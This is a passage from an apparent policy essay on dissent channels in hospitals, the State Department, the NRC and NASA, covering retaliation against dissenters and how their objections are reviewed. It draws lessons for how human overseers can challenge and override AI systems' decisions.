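People use Martha's Rule, a channel in English hospitals, far more. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at the age of 13, and it lets patients, families and staff request a rapid review when they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and more than 19,000 since September 2024.

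NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals had received 13,481 calls by March 2026, of which 4,336 (32 percent) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 58 percent led to a transfer or another change in treatment, which is about 19 percent of all calls. Most of the calls that weren't about acute deterioration concerned communication problems or clinical matters such as delayed tests and medication. An organisation that makes it this easy to object should expect many calls about things the channel wasn't designed for.

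The conditions under which families file help explain the heavier use. A relative's life may be at stake, a phone call takes little effort, and a different team does the review. Families may worry about annoying the ward staff, but unlike employees, they don't risk being denied a promotion.

Hospital staff, whose position is closer to an AI overseer's, made only 14 percent of the calls. Of their calls, 60 percent concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29 percent of families' calls. Staff may call less because they have other ways to get help or because they fear their colleagues' reactions, but the figures can't show which.

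Calls increased partly because the scheme expanded from 148 hospital sites to 214 in August 2025. But monthly calls had already nearly tripled before then, from 248 to 728, while the number of sites barely changed (more wards at those sites may have joined). Even so, in March 2026 there was only about one call for every 1,300 hospital admissions in England.

Low awareness may be holding the number down. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha’s Rule* describes a small local survey of 115 people between April and June 2026, in which 43 percent had heard of the scheme and 65 percent said they would feel comfortable using it. Knowing about the scheme in advance may not be enough, since *Patient and relative understanding of Martha’s Rule* cites evidence that difficulty remembering the procedure when a patient is deteriorating limits its use. A channel for urgent objections should therefore be visible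 where people will need it.

Some of the calls resemble challenges to an automated all-clear. Hospitals use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 81 percent of these calls, the score would not have triggered an escalation. Yet 69 percent of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment, which suggests that many callers had noticed something the score did not reflect.

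NHS England warns against using these figures to compare the two methods. The ward team might have changed the treatment anyway, and the data include no comparison group of similar patients for whom nobody called. The data also leave out patients who got worse without a call. The NIHR Policy Research Unit's *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) studied how three hospital trusts introduced the scheme, and a three-year national evaluation began in July 2026.

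It is also unclear how much the reviews would cost if use kept growing. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven trusts needed no extra clinical staff, but those departments received only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026.

### Corporate hotlines

Many companies have hotlines through which employees can report suspected misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a firm that runs such systems for other companies, and found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This suggests that when employees file few reports, problems often exist but go unreported, and that managers who hear about a problem early may be able to fix it before it reaches a court.

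The correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer laws, so persuading employees elsewhere to report more might not reduce lawsuits. Hotline reports also differ from many challenges to AI decisions. An employee who reports fraud is accusing someone of breaking a rule, while an overseer who thinks an AI system's alert threshold is too low may be disagreeing with a choice its designers made in good faith.

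## Retaliation against people who object

Investigators have confirmed only a few cases of retaliation against people who used a dissent channel, but many more believe it happened to them. Some may be mistaking ordinary setbacks for retaliation. Much retaliation also probably takes forms that nobody can prove.

### Confirmed cases at the State Department

POGO describes two cases in which official investigators confirmed retaliation for using the Dissent Channel. In both, the ambassador responsible stayed in the job.

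The first case concerned Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Australia. Some of his messages criticised the Australian government at a politically awkward time. In 1978 a State Department board that hears employment disputes found that an ambassador had retaliated against Purcell, who had retired under pressure. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but this helped him less because he had already retired. It penalised nobody, and the ambassador served for another three years.

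In the mid-1990s two officers at the embassy in Dublin used the channel to oppose a US visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which had not yet disarmed. Their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, favoured the visa and retaliated against both. After the department's inspector general substantiated their complaints, Secretary of State Warren Christopher formally reprimanded Smith. The department did not publish the inspector general's report.

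Nobody knows how many other cases there have been, because the inspector general's office doesn't record whether a retaliation complaint involves the Dissent Channel. The office told POGO in 2020 that the latest formal complaints of this kind were from 2014 and 2015, and that it hadn't substantiated either.

Some cases are hard to classify because a dissenter's final rank can obscure earlier harm to their career. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who led the department's work on Cyprus, wrote a dissent memo arguing that US policy had failed to prevent a foreseeable disaster there. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger removed him from the assignment shortly afterwards. Boyatt later became an ambassador, and he credited the "old boy network" with saving his career.

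### The 2017 travel-ban memo

In early 2017, more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a Dissent Channel memo against President Trump's first ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. After the memo leaked, White House press secretary Sean Spicer said the signatories "should either get with the program or they can go". Several senators wrote to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that the remark seemed to be a veiled threat. Department policy prohibits retaliation against people who use the channel, but a public warning like this can discourage others from using it even if no retaliation follows.

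Bethany Milton, the memo's main author, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her. She knew of one person who she believed had suffered retaliation and who retired quietly instead of fighting it. The number of signatories probably gave them some protection that most filers lack, because the department could hardly sideline a thousand people without disrupting its own work.

### Surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

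The NRC surveyed people who had used its dissent processes to object to settled positions. According to POGO, every respondent to the 2016 survey reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings, but very few people responded.

The figures come from an internal study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both of the NRC's dissent processes. The commission blacked out the numbers of respondents and most of their answers when it released the study in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Dave Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, obtained a complete copy of the page with these results. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he calculated from the percentages that about nine people had answered a 2013 survey. In the 2016 survey, either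 0 or 100 percent of respondents chose each answer, so the survey could have had only one respondent.

Lochbaum thinks more than one filer reported harm in the survey, because several told him privately that they had. There can't have been many, however, because only about ten people would have been eligible. The survey covered cases closed between 2014 and 2016, and staff filed just over three objections of this type a year.

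The NRC also surveyed people who had objected to drafts. Government Executive reported that in the 2013 results, 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. A quarter thought they had missed out on promotion, and a quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 percent said that anyone had fully considered their views before the decision.

The released study doesn't show how many people gave these answers. The 75 percent could be six people out of eight or 42 out of 56. In its 2013 survey, the NRC also asked filers which harms they had suffered without first asking whether they had suffered any, a question it added in 2016. Filers with nothing to report may have skipped the list, which would have raised the percentages. In the later survey, a smaller share of people who had objected to drafts believed their ratings had suffered, but the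 NRC withheld the exact figures.

Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post that defends the process, objects that unhappy filers are the most likely to answer such surveys. Pedersen warned readers not to generalise from the results, but also not to use their limitations to dismiss what filers had reported.

The NRC's surveys of all its staff are more reliable, with a response rate of 70 percent in 2015. According to POGO, 20 percent of respondents that year did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum reports that 68 percent believed they could, which leaves about 12 percent undecided. The same survey found that 20 percent had heard of someone in the past year who had received a negative reaction after expressing a different view. This second figure doesn't show how many incidents there were, since many people may have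 heard about the same one.

These results are a warning sign by the NRC's own standards. According to the NRC study, when a fifth or more of a nuclear plant's workers fear retaliation, the commission has historically treated this as a possible problem for the plant's management. But the share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015.

Formal complaints of reprisal are much rarer than fear of it. Pedersen asked the staff union and the offices that might receive complaints for their figures, and found about five reports of reprisal in three years. Some may be duplicates, and she couldn't find out how the cases ended.

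For its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 17 people who had filed non-concurrences. It confirmed that several of them had received lower ratings in the period right after they objected, but could not establish that the objections were the reason. Journalists reported that the inspector general had substantiated several of the claims, but the audit confirmed only the lower ratings, not retaliation.

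Other filers came to no obvious harm. An NRC spokesman pointed to the chief of the risk analysis division, who objected to a staff paper on renewing reactor licences and still held his management job a few months later. A few months is a short time, though, and a division chief is probably safer than most staff. At the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, the ombudsman told POGO there were no known allegations of retaliation, but had received only two formal submissions in nine years.

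### Why quiet retaliation is hard to prove

Managers can usually punish dissent without dismissing anyone, because they decide who gets an interesting project, a training course or an invitation to a meeting, and they usually don't have to explain these choices. Joseph Cassidy, the diplomat who challenged US strategy in Iraq, told POGO that the State Department's system leaves a lot of room for "stealthy retaliation", because promotions and assignments depend on subjective judgements.

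Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who retired in 2018, filed three objections to settled positions. He wrote in 2017 that managers had since left him off projects and working groups in his own specialty, and had refused to support his trips to conferences that less involved colleagues could attend. He told the inspector general that one of these refusals might be retaliation, and says the office declined to investigate. Each of the managers' decisions could have an innocent explanation, such as a tight travel budget in the case of the conferences.

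The NRC's guidance on retaliation complaints lists four things that an employee's evidence must suggest before an investigation can go further:

1. The employee raised a concern.
2. The employer took an action that harmed the employee.
3. The people responsible for the action knew about the concern.
4. The concern was at least part of the reason for the action.

Emails and personnel files will often settle the first three. The fourth depends on what a manager was thinking, which can be unclear even to the manager. In one scenario in the NRC study, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's rating for communication because the employee's objection was badly written. The supervisor may sincerely be judging the writing, but is still punishing the employee for something they did while dissenting. The study suggests basing the rating on the employee's other writing.

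Looking for a pattern across filers doesn't solve the problem when there are so few of them. Suppose that one in five employees gets a lower rating than the year before for reasons unrelated to dissent. Among ten filers, about two would be expected to get a lower rating, but chance alone would produce four or more about 12 percent of the time. An investigator who found four could not rule out coincidence on that evidence.

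People who think they have suffered retaliation may also decide not to report it because they expect disbelief, inaction or further retaliation. The inspector general can refer a complaint back to the managers accused in it. Colleagues can also cause harm. Some filers told the NRC that colleagues had shunned them, but its anti-harassment policy covered harassment over matters such as race and sex, not over professional disagreements.

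Being investigated can itself be a punishment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* alleges that the NRC repeatedly investigated an inspector who had filed several objections about earthquake risk at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The group says the investigations found no wrongdoing, but the inspector's career suffered anyway.

### The State Department's fidelity criterion

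A promotion system can also discourage dissent through its published criteria. In July 2025 the State Department added "fidelity" to its criteria for promotion and tenure in the Foreign Service. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Changes Core Precepts* (2025), the criterion applies at every rank until 2028. Officers must show how they align themselves and their teams "quickly and completely" with the administration's priorities. When uncertain, they should side with the chain of command.

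A senior department official told Fox News that it was "unbelievable" that fidelity had not been a criterion before. Foreign Service officers represent the country abroad, the official argued, so the department should judge how faithfully they do it. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents the officers, objected that the criterion would reward people for yielding to political pressure rather than for their skill and expertise.

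The department's defence is reasonable as far as it concerns carrying out policy. People who use the Dissent Channel must still follow lawful orders, so an officer could in principle object to a policy and carry it out faithfully. The instruction about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with a dissent channel, because many objections start as a doubt about whether the official position is right. An officer who has to settle such doubts in favour of the chain of command has less reason to look into them.

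Rohit Nepal, the association's vice president for the State Department, wrote in *State VP Voice* that during the first months of evaluations under the new criteria in 2026, many officers had come to feel that someone was assessing every email and every comment in a meeting for loyalty. Nepal had disagreed with policies under presidents of both parties and still received strong evaluations, but some colleagues had recently lost their jobs or faced other consequences for working on diversity programmes that were official policy under the previous administration. If that is right, officers who faithfully carry out today's policy may not be safe under the next administration either.

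Nepal represents an organisation that opposes the change, and the column gives no figures, so it can't show whether promotion boards have marked down officers who dissented. Without regular figures on Dissent Channel messages, it is also hard to tell whether staff have become less willing to file them.

### Which protections work

Agencies have tried several ways of protecting filers, but few have measured whether these reduce retaliation.

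| Protection | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | NASA forbids investigators to identify a filer, and those who do so by accident must leave the case. | NASA's system has the highest known use of the US channels, but this doesn't show how filers fared. |
| Surrogate filer | The NRC lets anonymous filers use one. | Effect on retaliation unknown. |
| Independent investigation | The State Department's inspector general examines complaints of retaliation. | It confirmed the Dublin case, but inspectors general can only recommend action. |
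| Penalties | The Secretary of State reprimanded Ambassador Smith. | Confirmed retaliators have rarely faced penalties, so their deterrent effect is largely untested. |
| Awards | The NRC has given awards to staff who encourage or express different views. | In 2015, 58 percent of NRC staff thought colleagues received positive recognition for raising concerns. |
| Review of personnel decisions in advance | In 2004 the owners of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants set up a board to check proposed discipline, promotions and transfers for retaliation. | It can prevent harm before it happens, but its effect is unknown. |

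The most encouraging evidence concerns outside investigators who can punish an employer, as the NRC can at the nuclear plants it regulates. The NRC study reports that the commission received about 150 allegations a year of discrimination against people who had raised safety concerns, most of them from plant workers and contractors. It opened about 40 investigations a year, and it has issued fines and orders. The Union of Concerned Scientists, usually a critic, called the NRC's interventions at plants "both successful and sustainable". That judgement is based on selected cases rather than a controlled comparison, but the evidence for the other protections is weaker.

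The NRC had no central record of complaints from its own staff. In 2018 a working group proposed a neutral fact-finding process for allegations of retaliation. Congress later required the commission to report on its progress, and it did so in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. In early 2020 the commission told POGO that its human resources office would lead the future process. POGO notes that employees who file complaints may not see such an office as neutral, since it may have helped make the decisions they are complaining about.

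Outside powers do little good if nobody uses them. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Department of Energy protected workers at its contractors. Department officials described cases in which the department did little or nothing after contractors intimidated employees who had raised concerns. GAO warned that this reluctance to act could reduce workers' confidence in the channels for raising concerns. Purcell's colleagues could have lost confidence for a similar reason when his ambassador stayed in office.

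Anonymity is weakest in small groups. When Lochbaum appealed against the redactions in the reprisal study, the NRC replied that the survey had gone to very few people, many of whom had let the agency publish their names with their objections. If the results showed that all the respondents had felt a certain way, the public could work out what a particular filer had said, even with names removed.

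The content of an objection can identify its author too. If only three nurses worked with an AI monitoring system on the night it failed, an anonymous complaint about that night leaves the manager with three suspects. If two of them have praised the system, the manager will probably guess correctly. A surrogate can't do much about this. They could combine several complaints before passing them on, but that would delay urgent objections.

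### Overriding an AI system

A manager who depends on an AI system's results might resent an overseer who overrides it, even though the system itself won't. The manager may have promised savings from the system or have to meet a target for how quickly staff process cases, and overrides can put both at risk.

The surveys and investigations above concern disagreements with people, so they don't show how often employers punish staff for overriding AI.

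An employer could unintentionally penalise overseers for objecting. Suppose an insurance company pays a bonus to claims reviewers who accept the AI's recommendation in at least 95 percent of cases. A reviewer handles 400 claims in a month, and the AI is wrong about 30 of them. If the reviewer overrides those 30 recommendations and no others, the acceptance rate is 92.5 percent. The reviewer loses the bonus despite making no mistakes, while a colleague who accepts every recommendation receives it.

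A ban on deliberate retaliation wouldn't help this reviewer, because nobody set out to punish the overrides. The company would have to change the target. It could leave overrides that a second reviewer found correct out of the acceptance rate, or replace that rate with an accuracy check on a sample of each reviewer's decisions.

Anonymity would not help much either if the software records who made each override. But the same records could make retaliation easier to detect, because overrides are likely to be far more common than formal dissent. Suppose a large employer compares the ratings of 500 people who often override the AI with those of their colleagues. If 20 percent of the colleagues got a lower rating than the year before, about 100 of the 500 should have too. If 150 did, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a similar gap among ten people who filed formal dissents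 could easily be. The employer would still have to check how good the overrides were, because people who often override an accurate AI may be making more mistakes, which could justify their lower ratings.

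## Reviewing a challenge and answering it

Someone who files a challenge may get a short acknowledgement or a panel's written findings, depending on the organisation. The State Department promises a reply from senior officials. The NRC and the Energy Department also require an investigation but leave the decision to a manager. At the NRC, that manager usually heads the office that took the disputed position.

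### The State Department's reply

The department issued its first instructions for dissenters in November 1971. The Open Forum, a staff association that brought new ideas to the Secretary of State, objected that the instructions did not require the department to act on a dissent. According to Berndt and Holzer, the Forum wanted one office to pass dissents to senior officials and respond to what they recommended. In April 1972 the department gave this job to the Policy Planning Staff, a unit in the Secretary's office.

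Under the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a section of its staff manual, Policy Planning can reject a message that isn't about foreign policy or whose author could have used a normal route. Otherwise it immediately sends copies to the Secretary and a few other senior people. It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a "substantive reply" within 30 to 60 working days. The Congressional Research Service gave the same deadlines in 2017.

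The manual doesn't define a substantive reply. Nobody has to investigate the dissenter's claims or rule on them, and the dissenter has no right of appeal. Policy Planning may also ask other senior officials to help draft the reply, so the people responsible for a policy can help write the reply to a dissent against it.

POGO found that replies often avoid the merits of the dissent. One dissenter called the reply he received in 1975 "mealy-mouthed", and several former employees said more recent replies simply restated the administration's position. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a diplomatic security specialist, used the channel to argue that the department's security bureau should have more power to vet visa applicants. He later wrote that the department's leaders expressed some appreciation but didn't engage with his main concerns. The bureau's leaders were more receptive and used some of his recommendations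 as talking points in meetings with National Security Council officials.

These are the recollections of a few people. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent. Both accounts could be true, since even a reply from the Secretary may only restate the policy.

### The NRC's panel

NRC staff who object to a settled position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The NRC's directive on the process (2023) sets out the following steps, with target times in business days.

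1. Filing. The filer describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if it stands, and proposes alternatives. They can also suggest people to review the case.
2. Screening (10 days). The programme's manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement check that the issue is eligible. They can turn away an issue that the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information.
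3. Rapid resolution (10 days). The programme manager may bring the filer together with the official who will decide the case. If they agree on a solution and the filer withdraws the objection, the case ends there.
4. Choosing a panel (10 days). The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list. The chair usually comes from a different office from the one deciding the case. Panel members should have no authority over the filer and, as far as possible, should not have helped to form the disputed position.
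5. Agreeing on the issues. The panel writes a short summary of the filer's concerns and asks the filer to comment on it and agree to it. The review then stays within that summary.
6. The report (75 days from the panel's appointment). The panel examines records, interviews people and may consult outside experts. The filer's qualifications and motives should play no part. The filer receives a copy of the report.
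7. The decision (30 days). The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document decides, or passes the case to a deputy. The panel's conclusions are not binding. The decision-maker must send the filer the decision, the reasons and any follow-up actions, in enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis.
8. Appeal (77 days). An employee has 15 days to appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners. They don't have to appoint a new panel, and their decision is final. Contractors can't appeal.
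9. Publication. If the filer wants the case file made public, managers decide whether to release it and what to redact.

The targets for the first decision add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. A filer who takes the full 15 days to appeal could wait about 45 weeks for a final answer, even if everyone else meets their targets.

The agreed summary makes it harder for the panel to replace the filer's question with an easier one. The filer can also use the panel's report in an appeal to show where the manager departed from the findings. But the manager who makes the first decision may be defending their own office's work.

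Staff who object to a draft use the Non-Concurrence Process instead. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, explain that managers must summarise the objection in their own words and the objector must sign off on the summary. If the objector is still unhappy once the NRC issues the document, they can raise the same concerns as a Differing Professional Opinion. This gives them one hearing while the position is still easy to change and another before an independent panel. Confidentiality isn't practical at the draft stage, according to Harrison, presumably because colleagues know who is working on the document.

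### When the decision-maker disagrees with the panel

The Energy Department modelled its process partly on the NRC's but limited it to technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. POGO reports that a decision-maker there needs a senior department official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations. The rule is milder at the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, where, according to Harrison, a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

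| Agency | Who examines the objection | Who decides | What happens if they reject the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Policy Planning Staff, which drafts a reply | Nobody has to rule on it | There are no formal findings to reject |
| NRC | A panel, normally of three | The head of the office responsible for the disputed position, or a deputy | They must give reasons, and an employee can appeal |
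| Energy Department | A panel, sometimes of one person | A manager, who may work for the contractor involved | A senior department official must approve |
| FDA drug centre | A panel | The centre's director | They must write a memo giving reasons |

The Energy Department's rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but the panel that makes them can be weaker than the NRC's. The rule also depends on the senior official being willing to refuse a departure from the findings, and POGO gives no figures on how often officials have approved or refused one. The drug centre's rule had little chance to work in the nine years before POGO's report, because neither of the two objections filed there reached a panel.

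### Speed and thoroughness

According to POGO, most Differing Professional Opinion cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, while the recommended time was 120. The NRC's 2023 target of 135 business days is about 190 calendar days. If POGO's figures are in calendar days, the NRC has moved its target much closer to the time cases were taking.

Filers seemed less troubled by the delays than you might expect from the figures. In a 2013 survey, 89 percent of respondents thought the panel had reviewed their concerns on time. If Dave Lochbaum's estimate of about nine respondents is right, that was eight people.

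Harrison's 2018 review of both NRC processes collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions, and ended with 20 recommendations. Filers cared mainly about effectiveness, including whether reviewers were independent and would reach the right decision. The managers who decided cases cared more about efficiency. Harrison called this difference the project's biggest challenge, because the NRC needed to make the processes more effective while spending fewer staff hours on them.

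The main proposal was to match the effort to the importance of the issue. A group of experts would assess each case early on, and simpler cases could go to a smaller panel. Harrison also suggested letting the decision-maker skip the panel when an issue had come up before, nobody had offered relevant new information and the earlier review had been thorough. The 2023 directive includes the expert group and the smaller panels, but it lets a decision-maker skip the panel only if they completely agree with the filer. It deals with repeated issues through screening instead.

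These changes save time, but they give more power to whoever decides that an issue is minor or repeated. The tenth complaint about the same AI error could look like a repeat when it is evidence that the first fix failed, so screeners would need to treat a new occurrence as new information.

Pressure to speed up the process has continued. Lutz and Cole's report came out of a June 2025 workshop run by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new nuclear technology. Former NRC officials at the workshop said cases sometimes took years and distracted people from more important safety work. They also said some filers didn't expect to overturn a decision and only wanted the agency to acknowledge and record their view. Lutz and Cole recommend finding out early what a filer wants and offering ways to settle the matter without escalation. Most participants had held senior positions, so their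 emphasis on efficiency fits the pattern Harrison found among decision-makers. Even so, they wanted to keep the process, and one former branch chief said that without it, many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed.

On March 6, 2026, the NRC began rolling out a revision of both processes. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the revision aims to shorten each case significantly without compromising safety. It responds to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, and to an executive order on reforming the agency. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that debating disagreements leads to more technically rigorous decisions. The revision may have changed some of the steps and targets in the 2023 directive. To find out whether faster reviews are as good, the NRC would have to track whether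 problems that panels dismissed resurfaced.

### Did dissent change decisions?

A change of policy after a dissent doesn't prove that the dissent caused it. The best evidence would be a decision-maker's explanation of what changed and why, or a record that traces the objection to the decision. Few of the known cases have either.

A 2019 NRC case provides some of the strongest evidence that dissent can lead to change. An employee filed a Differing Professional Opinion about nuclear reactor fuel, lost, and appealed. POGO reports that the agency then clarified its policies and processes. The executive director wrote to the employee that important changes had been or would be made "as a result of your willingness to participate in this process". Because the director had decided the appeal, the letter is good evidence that the dissent mattered. But the director may have exaggerated its effect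 when thanking the employee, and clarifying a policy isn't the same as accepting the employee's technical argument. The dissent would also have had no effect without the appeal.

The evidence is similarly direct for a smaller success at the State Department in 1984. The US mission in Geneva objected to a strict ban on voting for new budget items at international organisations. Bird reports that Newell, the official who had imposed the ban, objected strenuously to the dissent, while the assistant secretary for humanitarian affairs supported it. The dispute went twice to two of the department's most senior officials. They kept the ban but allowed the ambassador to the United Nations to make exceptions. Bird's account traces each step from the dissent to the compromise, which makes coincidence unlikely.

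In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes wrote that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hindering US diplomacy in the region. The American Foreign Service Association gave him an award, stating that his message had led the State Department's leaders to reassess their approach. The association's president said the message had reached the Secretary of State. The Obama administration reportedly planned to dismantle the special office that Holmes had criticised, and the Trump administration eventually ended the special representative's position. Holmes plausibly prompted the reassessment, though the evidence comes from the organisation that honoured him. His influence on the later closure is much less certain, since a new administration carried it out, possibly for unrelated reasons.

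The best-known success is also one of the hardest to verify. A 1992 dissent message criticised the weak US response to the war in Bosnia, and the Congressional Research Service notes that people have credited it as an impetus for the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995. A former diplomat makes a similar claim in Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel*, but also says the message reflected widespread frustration with the policy. If many officials already agreed with the message, the policy might have changed without it. Three years of war, including the Srebrenica massacre, also gave the government reasons to act. The dissenters were arguably right about Bosnia, but that doesn't show that their message changed the policy.

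In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for a different policy on Syria. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them and, according to press reports, sympathised with their arguments. They got the serious hearing that many dissenters say they never get, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration changed its policy.

The dissent against dismantling USAID seems to have failed too. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) names ten officers who submitted a cable in March 2025. NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID* reports that more than 700 people signed what was apparently the same cable. The officers won an award for it, and the award text credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny of the decision. The text gives no evidence that the cable caused either,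 and the dismantling was already a major public controversy. Eric Burkett, one of the ten, told The Foreign Service Journal that he was proud of the effort "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

Another of the officers, Andrea Capellán, said the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reports that the site obtained the text and that a second source confirmed it was authentic. If Capellán is right, the denial was an unusually clear sign to the signatories that they shouldn't expect a reply to their arguments.

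A dissent can also fail because it is wrong. Just Security gives the example of the two officers in Dublin who opposed a 1994 visa for Gerry Adams, the Sinn Féin president. The visa turned out to be an early step towards the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland. Their ambassador was still wrong to retaliate, but rejecting their advice after a review would have been defensible. A high reversal rate is therefore not always a sign of good reviewing.

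### Why the known cases are a biased sample

How outsiders learn about dissents depends on the outcome. According to Just Security, some messages become public because the dissenter wins. Awards also publicize successful cases, and the people who write the citations have a reason to describe the results generously. At the NRC, a case is published only if the filer wants it to be and managers approve.

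Suppose staff file 100 dissents and 10 of them change a decision. If half of the successes become public but only a tenth of the failures do, outsiders will see 5 successes and 9 failures. They'll conclude that dissent works 36 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

Leaks can push the estimate the other way, because people are more likely to leak a protest against a major presidential policy than a proposal to reorganise an office, and the protest is probably less likely to succeed. Berndt and Holzer say that some recent dissents led to new policies but remain classified. That may be true, but nobody outside the government can check it. The known cases can show that dissent sometimes changes a decision, but not how often.

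An organisation can avoid this problem by recording the outcome of every challenge. Harrison recommended that the NRC track which objections made a positive difference. But people interviewed for the same review broadly agreed that the agency should keep its processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal response. Although that is a reasonable view of what an employer owes its staff, it would be too low a standard for an organisation that relies on challenges to catch an AI system's errors.

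### Who should review a challenge to an AI system

The people who build or run an AI system usually understand it best, but they also have the most to lose from a finding that it doesn't work. An overseer has good reason to doubt the answer to a challenge if they are the only reviewers, but reviewers who work without them may misunderstand the system.

The NRC's process suggests a way to divide the work. The system's owner provides the logs, test results and explanations, and people who didn't build or buy the system examine them and write the findings. The overseer should be able to nominate one of these reviewers and should agree to the summary of the objection. The owner can act on findings they accept, but should need approval from someone more senior to reject any, as at the Energy Department. That person's own success shouldn't depend on the system. Nobody has tested this combination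 on AI, but it addresses the main weakness of the NRC's version, which is that a manager can overrule an independent panel to defend their own office's position.

A panel would be too slow for most objections to a single output. If a radiologist disputes an AI's reading of a scan, a second radiologist can look at it the same day. The second reader should form a view before seeing the AI's prediction, since the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated AI predictions as independent evidence when they weren't. A complaint about a pattern of errors needs someone who can analyse many cases, and a challenge to the deployment itself should go to managers above the person who chose the system.

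Independent reviewers may be hard to find. A small hospital might have to borrow an expert from another hospital, and it needs a contract that gives reviewers access to the supplier's records. At an AI company, people outside the team that built a model may still want the company to release it on time. The Energy Department faces a similar problem with its contractors. A contractor's manager can make the first decision on an employee's objection, but the employee can appeal to the department. An AI company's staff would likewise need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

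### What a reply should contain

An organization can reply to a complaint without addressing it. In response to the nurse Elven Mitchell's complaint about false alerts, Kaiser Permanente said that it tests and monitors its tools, which could be true even if half the alerts are false, as Mitchell estimated. The company was answering a journalist rather than a formal challenge, but an overseer who received the same answer would have learned nothing about the alerts.

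A reply on the merits should state the objection in terms the overseer accepts and answer each part of it. It should describe the evidence the reviewers examined, including any that supports the overseer, and explain how it led to the decision. If something will change, the reply should name the person responsible and give a date. If nothing will change, it should say what new evidence would justify another review. It should also explain how to appeal.

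Suppose reviewers check all 400 alerts from one month and find that 190 were false. They tell the nurse that the estimate was about right, and that a higher alert threshold would have prevented 80 of the false alerts but missed 6 patients who were getting worse. The hospital therefore keeps the threshold, but by the end of the month a named manager will stop the system from sending repeat alerts about patients whom a nurse has just checked. The nurse can ask to see the six cases, and can appeal the decision on the threshold if the bedside staff had already noticed that those patients were getting worse.

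## Pausing a contested decision and overruling an objection

Reviewing a challenge can take months, as it often does at the NRC. Meanwhile, the organisation must either carry out the disputed decision or wait. NASA usually waits, but a manager can go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk. Offshore drilling rules let any worker stop a dangerous job immediately. British ministers can overrule their most senior official if they put the order in writing.

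### NASA's Formal Dissent process

NASA created its dissent process after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The agency renamed it from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent" in 2020. NASA (2020) explains that the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data.

The agency's governance handbook, NASA (2023), gives team members three choices when they assess a decision. They can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent goes through these steps:

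1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved through the process.
2. The two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what each recommends. In urgent cases, managers can let them argue the case orally instead.
3. They present their views together to the next level of management. Since 2020, at least two levels above the original decision must hear about the dissent.
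4. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.
5. The dissenter can appeal one level at a time, up to the NASA Administrator. POGO learned of at least two cases that went that far.

According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, an older guide, writing the joint statement may settle the dispute before it goes higher. If not, the statement presents the issue efficiently to the next manager. These steps don't include an independent panel like the NRC's, so a dissenter depends on a more senior manager taking the argument seriously.

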